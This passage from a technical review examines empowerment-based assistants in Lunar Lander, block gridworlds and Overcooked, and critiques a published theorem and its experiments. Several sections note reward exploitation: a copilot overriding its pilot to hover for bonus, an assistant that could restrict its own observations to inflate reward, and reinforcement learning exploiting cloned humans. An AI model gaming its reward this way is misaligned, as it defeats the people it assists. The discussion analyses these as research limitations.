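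Fine-tuning with each person is harder to assess. Both copilots received 50 attempts of fine-tuning, so it can explain the gap only if the bonus made those attempts more useful. It may have, because the bonus gives the copilot feedback at every step, whereas a copilot that succeeds 17% of the time has only eight or nine successful landings to learn from. Du and colleagues had predicted that the bonus would produce a useful assistant faster.

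A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues doubted that the copilots learned anything in 50 attempts after 500 attempts of pretraining, and suggested comparing them with copilots that had only the pretraining. The published paper has no such comparison. Participants agreed that both copilots got better over time, but the participants were also getting better at the game, and the two effects would feel much the same to them.

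The steadier flight seems the most likely main cause, because it had already appeared in the simulations and participants noticed it. The study's results can all be explained without assuming that the copilot learned much about any individual.

### Hovering

Du and colleagues found that a higher bonus weight makes the copilot focus more on stability. If the weight is too high, the copilot overrides the person and hovers without ever landing.

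A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues explained why this might happen. As the lander approaches the landing site, more of the random rollouts end in the same place, so the variance falls. The copilot therefore loses its bonus by landing, and only the landing reward makes up for that loss.

The balance also depends on how well the copilot can tell where the person wants to go. Suppose a successful landing is worth 100 points and any failure, including running out of time, costs 100. If the copilot has a probability $p$ of landing in the right place, trying to land is worth $200p - 100$ points on average. Hovering until time runs out is worth $B - 100$, where $B$ is the total bonus collected in the air. If we ignore the bonus earned on the way down, hovering is the better choice whenever

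$$B > 200p$$

With $B = 50$, the copilot should land if its chance of success, $p$, is 0.5, since $200p$ is then 100, and hover if $p$ is 0.1, since $200p$ is then 20. With ten times the weight, $B$ is 500 and the copilot should always hover, because $200p$ is at most 200.

An empowerment weight that works with one pilot can be too high for another whose commands are harder to interpret. Du and colleagues chose a weight of 0.001 using simulated pilots and used the same value with people. It worked well on average, but they do not report how many failed attempts ended in a crash and how many ran out of time.

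Copilots trained without empowerment can also hover. Participants in the study by Reddy and colleagues found the copilot too aggressive in stabilising the lander and slowing its descent, and that copilot had a penalty for speed and tilt instead of an empowerment bonus. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, recorded an extreme case with a simulated drone that had to fly to a target. A laggy pilot flying alone reached the target 67.6% of the time and crashed 23.4% of the time. With a copilot trained on that same pilot, it crashed 0.8% of the time but reached the target only 6% of the time. That copilot's reward had no empowerment term either, only penalties for crashing and flying out of bounds and an incentive to fly slowly and level.

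### New people, new tasks and different physics

Du and colleagues tested their copilots on one task, while the copilots were still learning from the people they assisted. The tests ran in the same simulated physics used to compute the empowerment bonus. Other copilot studies changed one or more of these conditions, but without an empowerment bonus.

Reddy and colleagues pretrained their copilot without a pilot, then fine-tuned it with each of 12 people. They made the lander's legs sturdier because the standard game was too hard. Unlike Du and colleagues, they also had people fly alone, and every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less with the copilot. In their simulations, the training partner mattered for some simulated pilots but not others. Laggy landed 29% of the time with a copilot trained alone and 31% with one trained with Laggy. Sensor landed 2%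 of the time with a copilot trained alone and 46% with one trained with Sensor, probably because Sensor's commands signal direction and a copilot has to learn to interpret them that way.

Schaff and Walter gave their lander copilot, without fine-tuning, to 16 people who had not been involved in its training. The copilot adds a correction to the person's command. It learns to avoid crashes while keeping its corrections small, and it gets no reward for landing at the flags. During training, Schaff and Walter paired it with simulated versions of nine beginners, switching between them. They made these by behaviour cloning, which means training a program to predict the commands recorded from human players.

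Alone, these clones landed at the flags 0.3% of the time and crashed 99.6% of the time. With the copilot, they crashed 1.5% of the time but still landed 0.3% of the time. Real people with the same copilot landed 90% of the time. In this case, the clones' landing rate did not predict people's success, although the fall in crashes was a good sign. The gap between the clones' and people's results also supports the idea that people can use a steadier lander in ways that a fixed program cannot.

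The 90% does not show that this training method works better than an empowerment bonus, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Schaff and Walter used continuous thrust instead of six commands and trained for 100 million steps, at least 200 times as many as Du and colleagues used in pretraining.

A copilot sometimes did better with a pilot it hadn't trained with. In Schaff and Walter's simulations, a laggy pilot landed 55.2% of the time with the copilot trained on it, and 82.8% with a copilot trained on a noisy pilot. They suspect that the noisy pilot gave the copilot more varied experience. But the clones crashed 48.1% of the time with the noisy-trained copilot, and Schaff and Walter chose the clone-trained copilot for the tests with people. No one tried the noisy-trained copilot with people, so it's unclear whether cloning was necessary.

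Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* that cloned pilots need a lot of data and become unreliable when the copilot takes them into unfamiliar situations. Their simulated operator instead looks up similar commands in less than five minutes of recorded human control and replays the short sequence that followed. When 16 people operated a real robot arm, copilots trained with this simulated operator helped beginners succeed more often and experienced operators work faster.

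A copilot can also help with a new task. In Schaff and Walter's experiment, the same copilot helped participants fly to a target floating in the air, sometimes in a corner of the screen where the copilot had no reason to go in training. Du and colleagues tested only landing. Their copilot's reward included landing at the flags, so it might well have tried to land when the person wanted to stay in the air.

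The physics changed most in Reddy and colleagues' study with a real drone. They pretrained the copilot in a simulator that treated the drone as a single point, with perfect sensors, perfectly executed commands and no outside forces. They then fine-tuned it on real flights with each of four people, who had to land the drone on a pad with its camera pointing at a chosen object. The participants rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with the copilot. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal because the sample was small.

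That copilot could use real flights to correct what it had learned earlier. An empowerment copilot could also see from real flights where the drone actually went, but its rollouts would still come from the idealised simulator, so its bonus would still be calculated for a drone that wind cannot push off course.

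## Contrastive estimates of empowerment in harder gridworlds

Du and colleagues' method, AvE, scored states by running the true environment forward with random actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers, Ellis and colleagues, replaces those runs with neural networks that learn from ordinary play. Their assistant, ESR (Empowerment via Successor Representations), does well in versions of the block gridworld where AvE does worse than an assistant that moves at random.

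### Scoring what the person actually does

Effective empowerment drops the maximum from the usual formula and uses the policies that the person and the assistant are actually following:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_h,\pi_r)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_{h,t};\,s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a_{h,t}$ is the person's action at step $t$, and $s^+$ is a state a random number of steps later in the same run, about ten on average when $\gamma = 0.9$. The sum covers the whole run, so the assistant gains by taking the person somewhere their actions will matter later.

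Suppose a corridor forks and each branch leads to a different room. The capacity of that choice is 1 bit, regardless of how the person walking tends to choose. The effective empowerment is also 1 bit for someone who takes each branch half the time, but only 0.47 bits for someone who turns left nine times in ten, and zero for someone who always turns left. An assistant that clears a block from the right-hand branch for this last person gets no reward. That may be sensible, and Myers and colleagues present it as an advantage because the assistant helps people reach the states they want, not all states. But the score is the same whether the person dislikes the branch or gave up on it because it was always blocked.

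The information in an action can't exceed the uncertainty about it. If a simulated human follows a fixed rule and the state includes its goal, its effective empowerment is therefore zero everywhere. The score works only if the human's moves are partly random or the networks aren't given the goal. When the goal is hidden, each move is evidence about where the human is heading, so the score reflects information about the goal without requiring a list of candidate goals. Myers and colleagues call their gridworld partner a simulated human but don't explain how it chooses its moves.

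The paper also describes mutual information geometrically, as the distance from the person's average future to the most distant future that one action can bring about. This is true of ordinary empowerment, where the action probabilities are chosen to maximise mutual information. Under the person's actual behaviour, mutual information is the average distance across actions, weighted by how often the person takes each one. For the person who turns left nine times in ten, the left turn is 0.15 bits from the average future and the right turn is 3.32 bits from it. The weighted average is the 0.47 bits above, whereas the geometric description would give 3.32.

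### Three networks and a subtraction

To compute the score directly, the assistant would need the probability of every later state after every action. Myers and colleagues estimate it by training networks to recognise which future belongs to which present. Each network turns its input into a list of 100 numbers, called a *representation*:

- $\phi(s,a_r,a_h)$ represents the present, including the assistant's action and the person's.
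- $\phi'(s,a_r)$ represents the present without the person's action.
- $\psi(s^+)$ represents a later state.

The inner product of two representations (multiply them number by number and add up the results) measures how well a present and a future match. For training, the program takes $N$ moments from past play, each with a state that really followed it, and the networks have to pair them up correctly. If $x_i$ is the representation of the $i$th present and $y_i$ that of its true future, training maximises

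$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i^\top y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j^\top y_i}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right future for a given present, and the second is the probability of picking the right present for a given future. With four pairs, a network that has learned nothing gives each candidate a probability of one in four. This training is called *contrastive* because the networks learn by contrasting true pairs with false ones.

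After ideal training, each inner product equals the logarithm of a ratio, up to a constant. For $\phi$, the ratio compares how likely the later state is after this present with how likely it is in general. For $\phi'$, it is the same comparison without knowledge of the person's action. Subtracting one from the other cancels the general likelihood, and the result becomes the assistant's reward:

$$r=\bigl(\phi(s,a_r,a_h)-\phi'(s,a_r)\bigr)^{\top}\psi(s^+)\;\approx\;\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a_r,a_h)}{P(s^+\mid s,a_r)}+\text{constant}$$

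Suppose the person steps east and later turns up in the far room. If that happens after 30% of eastward steps from this spot but only 10% of all steps from it, the ratio is 3 and the reward is 1.58 bits. If every step were equally likely to lead there, the reward would be zero. Individual rewards can be negative, but their average is the mutual information.

Myers and colleagues say that the leftover constant does not change which policy is best. This is true if every run has the same length. But if a run ends when the human reaches the goal, a positive constant rewards the assistant for delaying, much as the bonus in Lunar Lander could reward the copilot for hovering.

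### What "model-free" removes

Training repeats three steps:

1. The human policy and the current assistant act together for one run, and the program stores the states and both sides' actions.
2. The three networks train on moments from the store.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant's policy, using the difference of inner products as its reward.

Myers and colleagues call the objective model-free, meaning that nobody has to write down the rules of the environment or simulate it from a chosen state. The missing wall in the corner example would not mislead this assistant for long, because its networks learn from pushes that actually happened.

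The networks do contain another kind of model, since $\phi$ predicts the future from the present. That future depends on the environment's rules, the person's habits and the assistant's own policy, and the networks cannot separate these influences. If a different person takes over, the predictions become wrong even though the environment is unchanged. Stored runs from earlier in training were also generated with older versions of the assistant's policy, so the estimates can lag behind the current one.

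Errors in the networks become errors in the reward, and reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest, including states whose empowerment the networks overestimate. Such errors are most likely in situations that were rare in training. For example, if a person is trapped most of the time, the networks get few examples of what that person would do with an open door.

The algorithm also takes the human policy as an input. The assistant needs a partner who keeps playing, though it doesn't need to know the probabilities behind that partner's choices. The published plots cover roughly 250,000 steps for the easiest gridworld and about 1.5 million for the hardest. At one step per second, a real person would have to play without a break for about three days in the easiest and 17 days in the hardest. Myers and colleagues list this trial-and-error learning as a limitation.

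*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, a later paper, trains its assistant on recorded human text instead of with a simulated human. A language model estimates how predictable each possible continuation is, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold. Under certain assumptions, this calculation approximates an upper limit on the empowerment of the text the assistant takes over.

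### Two, five, seven and ten blocks

Myers and colleagues reran the block gridworld with two blocks, as in the original benchmark, and then with five, seven and ten. They averaged results over 20 random seeds. Besides AvE and a random assistant, they tested goal inference and a method that recovers the human's reward from learned estimates of action values.

The paper reports its results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. The step counts and reward values below are approximate readings from the axes. The reward values show the scale of the rewards, not any assistant's score.

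| Blocks | Training steps shown | Highest mark on reward axis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000 | 30 | ESR and AvE end up about equal, but AvE learns faster |
| 5 | 400,000 | 20 | ESR clearly ahead |
| 7 | 600,000 | 20 | ESR clearly ahead |
| 10 | 1.5 million | 10 | ESR clearly ahead |

On the harder tasks, AvE did worse than the random assistant. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on everything but the easiest task.

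A random assistant is a fairly good baseline here because it keeps changing the layout, so a trapped human eventually gets out. An assistant with a misleading score can settle on a layout that keeps the human trapped, and more training won't help if the score still rewards that layout.

It is less certain why AvE's score became misleading. Myers and colleagues say that scoring random rollouts by their variance doesn't scale to complex environments. The earlier ambiguity about what the rollouts count suggests a more specific cause. If the assistant moves blocks during the rollouts and the proxy pools all coordinates, then with two blocks, four of the six coordinates describe blocks, and with ten blocks, 20 of the 22 do. The score would then mostly measure how freely the blocks can scatter, rather than the human's freedom. Rescoring the same layouts with the human's coordinates alone would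 test this explanation.

ESR also differs from AvE in how it defines empowerment, how it estimates it, and in using an assistant that plans for later empowerment. ESR works better in this environment, but the comparison doesn't show which of these differences is responsible. AvE had exact rollouts in Du and colleagues' version of the game, so a lack of accurate dynamics is unlikely to explain its failure.

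### How good are the estimates?

Myers and colleagues mainly use the rewards that the human collected to judge whether contrastive representations estimate empowerment effectively. This evidence is indirect because even a rough estimate can produce good behaviour in a task where opening up space is nearly always right.

A five-by-five grid, the size shown in the paper's ten-block illustration, allows only 6,900 placements of two blocks and a human, so a computer could calculate the exact effective empowerment of each placement and check the networks' estimates against it. The paper instead shows that estimated mutual information soon becomes positive in one training example and stays positive. This means the networks have learned some connection between the human's actions and later states, but the estimate could still be far too high or too low.

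Myers and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time. In the first, they left the assistant's action out of the representations, and ESR learned much less well, especially with many blocks. They suggest that knowing the assistant's action reduces noise and makes the true future easier to recognise.

Including that action also changes what the assistant maximises. Suppose a lamp lights only if the person and the assistant press different buttons, and the assistant picks its button at random. The person has no control over the lamp, and the formula for effective empowerment gives 0 bits. If the networks also receive the assistant's button as an input, the score is 1 bit, because once that button is fixed, the person's choice determines whether the lamp lights. The version that worked better therefore counts control that the person would have only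 by knowing the assistant's move in advance. This may do little harm in the gridworld, since the human can often react a step later.

In the second ablation, the assistant takes whichever action is most empowering now and ignores later rewards. It did far worse than the standard version with $\gamma = 0.9$. So a usable estimate isn't enough without planning, probably because freeing someone can take several block moves that bring no benefit until the last one. The plot compares greedy ESR only with standard ESR. Including AvE would have helped show how much of ESR's lead over it comes from planning.

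The third variant deals with noise in the reward, which depends on one randomly drawn later state. If the representations of later states follow a standard bell curve in every dimension, the average reward has an exact formula:

$$C_1\, e^{\|\phi\|^2/2}\,(\phi-\phi')^\top\phi$$

where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the two representations of the present and $C_1$ is a constant. Myers and colleagues found this version less effective and blame the extra structure it demands of the representations. The formula shows how demanding it is. For the probabilities to add up to 1, $C_1 e^{\|\phi\|^2/2}$ must equal 1 in every state, so all the vectors $\phi$ must have the same length. If one has length 2 and another length 3, the exponential factor rises from about 7 to 90, and the assistant will chase long vectors whether or not the person has any control there.

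### The theorem about human reward

Effective empowerment helps a person only if it tends to go with getting what they want. Myers and colleagues offer a theorem to connect the two, which they believe is the first formal link of this kind:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_h,\pi_r)}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J_\gamma(\pi_h)$$

$J_\gamma$ is the total reward the human collects, averaged over everything the human might want and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem has four premises:

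- **A Boltzmann-rational human.** The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the total reward expected to follow it. With $\beta = 0$ the human acts at random, and with a large $\beta$ almost always takes the best action.
- **Uniformly spread rewards.** Before observing the human, the assistant has no reason to expect them to value one state more than another.
- **Ergodicity.** Some pair of policies for the human and the assistant can reach every state.
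- **A long horizon.** $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

Even if the theorem is correct, rearranging it shows only that the human's reward is at least $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$, a bound that weakens as the human becomes more rational. A higher bound also doesn't imply a higher reward. With $\beta = 10$, one assistant could have an effective empowerment of 0.25 and give the human a reward of 0.9, while another has an effective empowerment of 0.36 and gives a reward of 0.2. Both satisfy the theorem, but maximising effective empowerment would select the second.

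The proof starts by using the chain rule to write the total information in a sequence of actions as a sum with one term per action. The terms of effective empowerment also account for the states in between, while the proof's total covers only the actions. This makes no difference if the actions determine those states, but with noise the effective empowerment terms can add up to more than the proof's total.

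The next step in the proof concerns long horizons. In an ergodic world, the current action has almost no effect on a state far enough in the future, but it still carries information about that state because both depend on what the person wants. For example, someone who likes the east room steps east now and will spend more time there later. The proof therefore replaces the action's information about the future state with its information about the person's rewards. At this limit, effective empowerment measures how much a person's actions reveal about their wishes, even though the method is meant to avoid inferring them.

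This step requires every state to stay reachable under the policies the person and the assistant actually follow, but the premise only requires this under some pair of policies. If the assistant shuts a door and never reopens it, although it could, the premise holds but the step fails. The side of the door the person was on when it closed then affects everything that happens afterwards.

The long horizon also weakens the assumption that the human is rational. Total reward stays between 0 and 1 however long the horizon, so as the horizon grows, a mistake that the person can undo takes away a smaller share of it. Suppose all the reward lies in one room, and a wrong turn delays the person by ten steps. With $\beta = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the person prefers the right turn by about 26 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the odds are nearly even, at 1.05 to 1. If rewards average zero, as the paper describes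 them, both sides of the theorem's inequality shrink towards zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so their limits do not show which side is larger at any particular $\gamma$.

The last part of the proof limits how much the actions can reveal about the rewards, and it contains two mistakes as printed. One is that it bounds the entropy of $K$ actions, each with $|A|$ options, by $\log(K|A|)$, although there are $|A|^K$ possible sequences. For ten steps with five options each, the maximum is 23.2 bits, but the printed bound gives 5.6.

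The other mistake concerns a lemma that limits the information in a Boltzmann-rational choice to $(\beta/e)^2$. The proof multiplies this limit by the square of the human's expected reward, which is at most 1, without justification. A single choice between two doors, with a prize worth 1 equally likely to be behind either, breaks the tighter limit. With $\beta = 1$, a human who knows where the prize is picks the right door 73% of the time. The choice carries 0.111 nats (about 0.16 bits) of information about the prize's location, but the tighter limit is 0.072 nats. This doesn't refute the theorem, because a final choice between two doors violates its premises about spread rewards and ergodicity. But the argument for the tighter limit uses neither premise, so it should have covered this case.

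A different proof might repair the result. Until then, the theorem gives little support to the experiments, which in any case used $\gamma = 0.9$.

The premises also show where effective empowerment could mislead an assistant. Someone who always confuses two lift buttons isn't Boltzmann-rational. They score the same on effective empowerment as anyone else, because their choice of button still determines where they go, but they never arrive where they meant to. Real people also care about some outcomes far more than others. Myers and colleagues note that other reward distributions would require a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to value. Their example of a conflict is a family that decides to have a child. This leaves fewer options for holidays, but an assistant should not discourage the decision for that reason.

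### Seeing the human's actions

The reward formula contains the person's action, so the assistant has to observe that action during training. In a gridworld, the program gives the assistant a number that identifies the move. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that actions could be hard to observe in practice, and leave inferring them automatically to future work.

Mistakes in reading actions would distort the score. If the assistant misreads one choice in ten at the fork in the corridor, a person with 1 bit of empowerment appears to have only 0.53 bits, the same loss as when one command in ten goes wrong. If the assistant reads actions more accurately in some places, it has a reason to keep the person there, even if they have no more control there than elsewhere.

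Inferring actions from movement has the opposite problem. If a crowd pushes someone east and the assistant records "stepped east", the recorded action predicts the later position very well, so the assistant mistakes the crowd's influence for the person's control. The variance proxy has a similar flaw when it counts noise as options.

Once trained, the assistant's policy takes only the current state as input, so it no longer needs the person's actions. The method assumes that the assistant and the person see the same state. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could exploit the reward. Their formulation also includes only one human. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses effective empowerment to measure what happens to other people in the same environment.

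## Overcooked and the copied human partner

The second experiment in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses the cooking game Overcooked and a partner that imitates recordings of real players. Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant, ESR, with real people, and they acknowledge that people may behave differently from the simulated partner. The results therefore depend on how accurately the partner imitates real players.

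### The kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of Overcooked to study teamwork between people and AI agents. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to a serving hatch. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. One soup takes at least nine interactions: six to pick up and drop three onions, and three to fetch a dish, fill it and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a standard game lasts 400 steps, or about a minute.

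Myers and colleagues report scores for three of the kitchens:

- **Cramped Room** is one small shared space where players easily bump into each other.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each player a separate half of the kitchen, with the pots in between. One player is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver soups.
- **Coordination Ring** is a narrow loop around a central counter, so players have to agree on which way round to walk.

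ESR earns nothing for soup. Its reward is its partner's estimated effective empowerment, and the game score only shows whether that helped.

### A partner made from recordings

Like Schaff and Walter's simulated pilots, the partner is a behaviour clone, in this case trained on recordings of Overcooked players. Carroll and colleagues recruited the players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about three minutes long. They discarded games in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. This removed the players who most needed an assistant, so the clones imitate people who cooperate fairly well.

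Clones sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, for example when two of them kept walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position.

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), Laidlaw and Dragan trained new clones on the same recordings without this rule. Myers and colleagues took the partner for their experiments from this work. Laidlaw and Dragan describe clones for Cramped Room and Coordination Ring but not for Asymmetric Advantages, so it's unclear where the partner in that kitchen came from. Myers and colleagues include Asymmetric Advantages in their table of results but discuss only the other two kitchens.

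The rules of the game also changed after Carroll and colleagues recorded the players. Soup used to start cooking by itself, but in Laidlaw and Dragan's version a player has to start it, so they inserted the missing action into the recordings. Myers and colleagues used another implementation and don't say whether its rules match what the clone learned. A mismatch would make the clone play worse than the people it imitates.

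### The scores

ESR had the highest score in every kitchen. Its rivals were AvE, reward inference and the random assistant, all familiar from the gridworld.

| Kitchen | Random | ESR | ESR's gain over random | AvE | Reward inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 59.36 | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 12.64 points (21%) | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 60.33 ± 0.26 |
| Coordination Ring | 6.02 | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 2.38 points (40%) | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 5.96 ± 0.20 |
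| Cramped Room | 69.26 | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 22.07 points (32%) | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 39.24 ± 0.35 |

The scores are averages over 15 random seeds in Cramped Room and five in Coordination Ring. Myers and colleagues don't report the number of seeds for Asymmetric Advantages or any error for the random assistant. They also don't say whether the ± figures are standard errors or standard deviations. If they are standard errors, ESR's gain over random is 5.4 times its error in Cramped Room, 3.4 times in Coordination Ring and 2.4 times in Asymmetric Advantages, so the gain in Asymmetric Advantages is the least certain.

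ESR's largest percentage gain, in Coordination Ring, is its smallest in soups delivered. At 20 points per soup, the gain there is 0.12 soups per game, or one extra soup about every eight games, compared with 1.1 per game in Cramped Room and 0.6 in Asymmetric Advantages. Even with ESR, the team in Coordination Ring delivered fewer than one soup every two games.

This conversion assumes that Myers and colleagues kept the original scoring, but they don't say that they did. Researchers often give agents extra points during training for useful steps such as putting an onion in a pot. If the table includes such points, the gain in Coordination Ring might not represent any extra soups.

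The cut-offs that Carroll and colleagues used to discard bad games are a rough estimate of what one person can score alone. Scaled down to 400 steps, they are about 73 points in Cramped Room, 93 in Asymmetric Advantages and 50 in Coordination Ring. If the games are comparable, the clone and ESR together outscored a lone person only in Cramped Room, and in Coordination Ring they scored about a sixth as much as a lone person.

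An assistant that stays out of the way and does nothing would have been a more useful baseline than a random one. A random assistant sometimes helps by accident and sometimes blocks the path, so ESR could beat it by helping or only by getting in the way less.

### How an assistant can do worse than random

Myers and colleagues write that AvE did no better than the random assistant. In Cramped Room, it scored 93% below random, delivering about one soup every four games. Reward inference also scored 43% below random there, so the problem isn't specific to empowerment.

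An assistant that contributes nothing still leaves its partner free to cook, so one that reduces the score this much is probably getting in the way. A clone without the random-action rule is easy to block. Suppose the assistant is standing between the clone and the serving hatch, and the clone tries to walk through it on 95% of steps. If two of a random assistant's six actions would clear the path, it moves aside after three steps on average, but an assistant that has learned to favor that spot could stay there until the game ends.

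The other kitchens fit this explanation. In Asymmetric Advantages, the players can't block each other, and AvE scored only 38% below random. It could still do harm there, for instance by taking a soup out of the pot and never serving it. In Coordination Ring, AvE scored close to random, but the team delivered so little with any assistant that AvE could hardly lower the score.

AvE also has little incentive to step aside for a delivery, because doing so would hardly change its score. The random runs behind the variance proxy would rarely complete the nine interactions that a soup requires, so their end states would differ mostly in where the players stand and what they hold. This is a guess, because Myers and colleagues don't describe how they set up AvE's random runs in Overcooked.

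Putting the random-action rule back would be a simple test. If AvE's score then rose sharply, much of its failure would be due to a partner that can't get itself unstuck, as with goal inference and the waiting human in the block gridworld. Counting collisions would also help, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes an interface that records them while people play Overcooked with AI agents.

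### How well clones predict results with people

Carroll and colleagues tested the same agents with clones and with people. Some agents had learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents, and another had trained with a clone. When they all played with a second clone, made from recordings not used for the first, the clone-trained agent did much better than the others.

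The researchers then had 60 people each play all five kitchens with one agent. The clone-trained agent still scored significantly higher overall than both rivals, but by a smaller margin. It was clearly ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better rival in the other two.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the lead shrank because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, agents trained with copies of themselves kept taking one route to the hatch even when someone was standing in the way. People noticed this and kept clear, which the clone could not learn to do. Scores with the clone correctly showed which agent would do best with people but exaggerated the differences between agents. Laidlaw and Dragan cite the study as evidence that scores with a clone correlate well with scores with people. That is reasonable, but it is only one study with three types of agent.

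In another experiment by Carroll and colleagues, an agent planned its moves using a model of its partner. It did well when the model was the same clone it was playing with. When the model was the other clone, trained on different games played by the same group of people, the agent got stuck in loops. The researchers had made the clones deterministic for this test, which may have made loops more likely, but the result still shows that an agent can depend on details of one clone that a very similar clone doesn't share.

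Researchers still use clones of these players. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains one clone on about 70% of the games and a second, used only for evaluation, on the rest. This guards against an agent scoring well merely because it learned its training partner's quirks. But the evaluation clone for each of the three kitchens in the table above learned from just five games, or about 15 minutes of play, and it doesn't adapt during a game either.

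Work on the card game Hanabi suggests that clones can be unreliable with unfamiliar partners. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) finds that clones follow human conventions but generalise poorly. When two clones played with one stronger simulated human, the median score was at least 17 out of 25 but the mean was much lower, which suggests that most games went fairly well and some went very badly.

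Several recent Overcooked studies recruited people as well:

- *CooT* (2025) had 36 people play with four agents, one of them a behaviour clone, and rank them.
- *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) recruited 40 people for two of the most complex kitchens.
- *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used games of 2,400 steps instead of the usual 400 or 600, partly to compare how well agents adapt to a person during a game.

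No one has tested ESR this way in Overcooked. Longer games would suit such a test because they would also give people time to work out what the assistant is doing.

### One clone in three roles

Myers and colleagues trained and tested ESR with the same clone. The clone's habits also determine the reward, because effective empowerment depends on what the partner does. Laidlaw and Dragan had trained two clones per kitchen, each on a separate set of games, and released the models. Testing ESR with the other clone would have been an easy first check, but Myers and colleagues report no such test.

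A clone can also make people look less predictable than they are. Suppose half of the recorded players always walk clockwise round Coordination Ring and the other half always walk anticlockwise. The clone's action depends only on the current state, so it goes each way half the time, and its choice can carry 1 bit of information. Each real player has a fixed habit, so their choice carries 0 bits for someone who knows that habit. Laidlaw and Dragan emphasise this kind of consistency, noting that someone who has gone round an obstacle on one side will probably go round the same side again.

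An assistant trained with the clone would therefore learn to keep both directions open for a person who uses only one. This may be harmless, but effective empowerment is meant to focus on what a particular person does, and here it reflects the average behavior of several people.

The reward can also favour a confused partner. As at the fork in the corridor, a clone that wavers between two routes can produce a higher reward than one that nearly always takes the same route. The clone learned from people playing with people, so an assistant that behaves strangely may lead it into situations the recordings don't cover, where its choices could be close to random. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit such weaknesses in a cloned human. ESR's higher scores suggest it wasn't mainly exploiting them, but Myers and colleagues didn't check.

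In other situations, the same reward encourages real help. Laidlaw and Dragan found that most of the players' recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. If a clone stays on 90% of steps and divides the rest equally among its five other actions, each action can carry at most 0.70 bits of information. If it stays on 60% of steps, the limit is 1.90 bits. An assistant can therefore raise the limit on its reward by giving its partner less reason to wait, which probably also means the pair makes more soup.

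The clone also differs from the Boltzmann-rational human in Myers and colleagues' theorem. Laidlaw and Dragan found that a Boltzmann-rational model predicted people's moves no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens they studied. It did better when they left out the "stay" actions, but the clone was still more accurate. Even a sound version of the theorem would therefore not directly explain ESR's results in Overcooked.

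### What might change with people

AvE and reward inference would probably score higher with people than with the clone, at least in Cramped Room, because people can walk round an assistant, wait for it to move or learn where it usually stands. ESR leads AvE by 86 points there, so it might well stay ahead, but the gap would probably shrink, as it did in Carroll and colleagues' study.

The random assistant's scores could rise too. People can't learn to predict random actions, but they can do most of the work themselves. In Coordination Ring, the clone and the random assistant scored 6 points together, compared with about 50 for a person working alone. ESR's 2.4-point advantage is too small to rely on if the partner changes that much.

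It's harder to predict how ESR itself would do with a human partner. In one example from Coordination Ring, it waits for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then adds another, although a different pot is nearly full. The clone acts whether or not the assistant is waiting for it, so following its lead works. A person might wait to see what the assistant does, and then neither would start. A person might also notice that the assistant follows them and use this to direct it, which could raise the score above anything the clone achieved. Something similar may have happened in Lunar Lander, where real people landed far more often than Schaff and Walter's cloned pilots did with the same copilot.

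People would also take ESR into situations it never encountered while playing with the clone. Its learned estimates could be wrong there, and it learns too slowly to correct them within a few games.

### Empowerment as a remedy for overfitting

Another line of research uses empowerment to stop agents from depending too much on their training partners. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) observe that agents trained together often expect particular behaviour from each other instead of reacting to it. They add an empowerment bonus to the task reward. One version, *transfer empowerment*, is the most information that one agent's action could carry about another agent's next action. It is high when the second agent reliably responds to the first. The program computes it with a learned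 model of the environment's dynamics.

In one task, a speaker who knows the target sends symbols to a listener who has to go there. With three landmarks and three symbols, the listener reached the target in 91.1% of games with the bonus and 92.0% with a standard method, which is no real difference. With six landmarks, five symbols and obstacles that only the speaker could see, the bonus raised success from 40.5% to 61.1%. In another task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. A related bonus, which rewarded the agents' joint influence on the next state, raised success from 80.5% to 95.9% and cut collisions from 53.3% to 13.3%.

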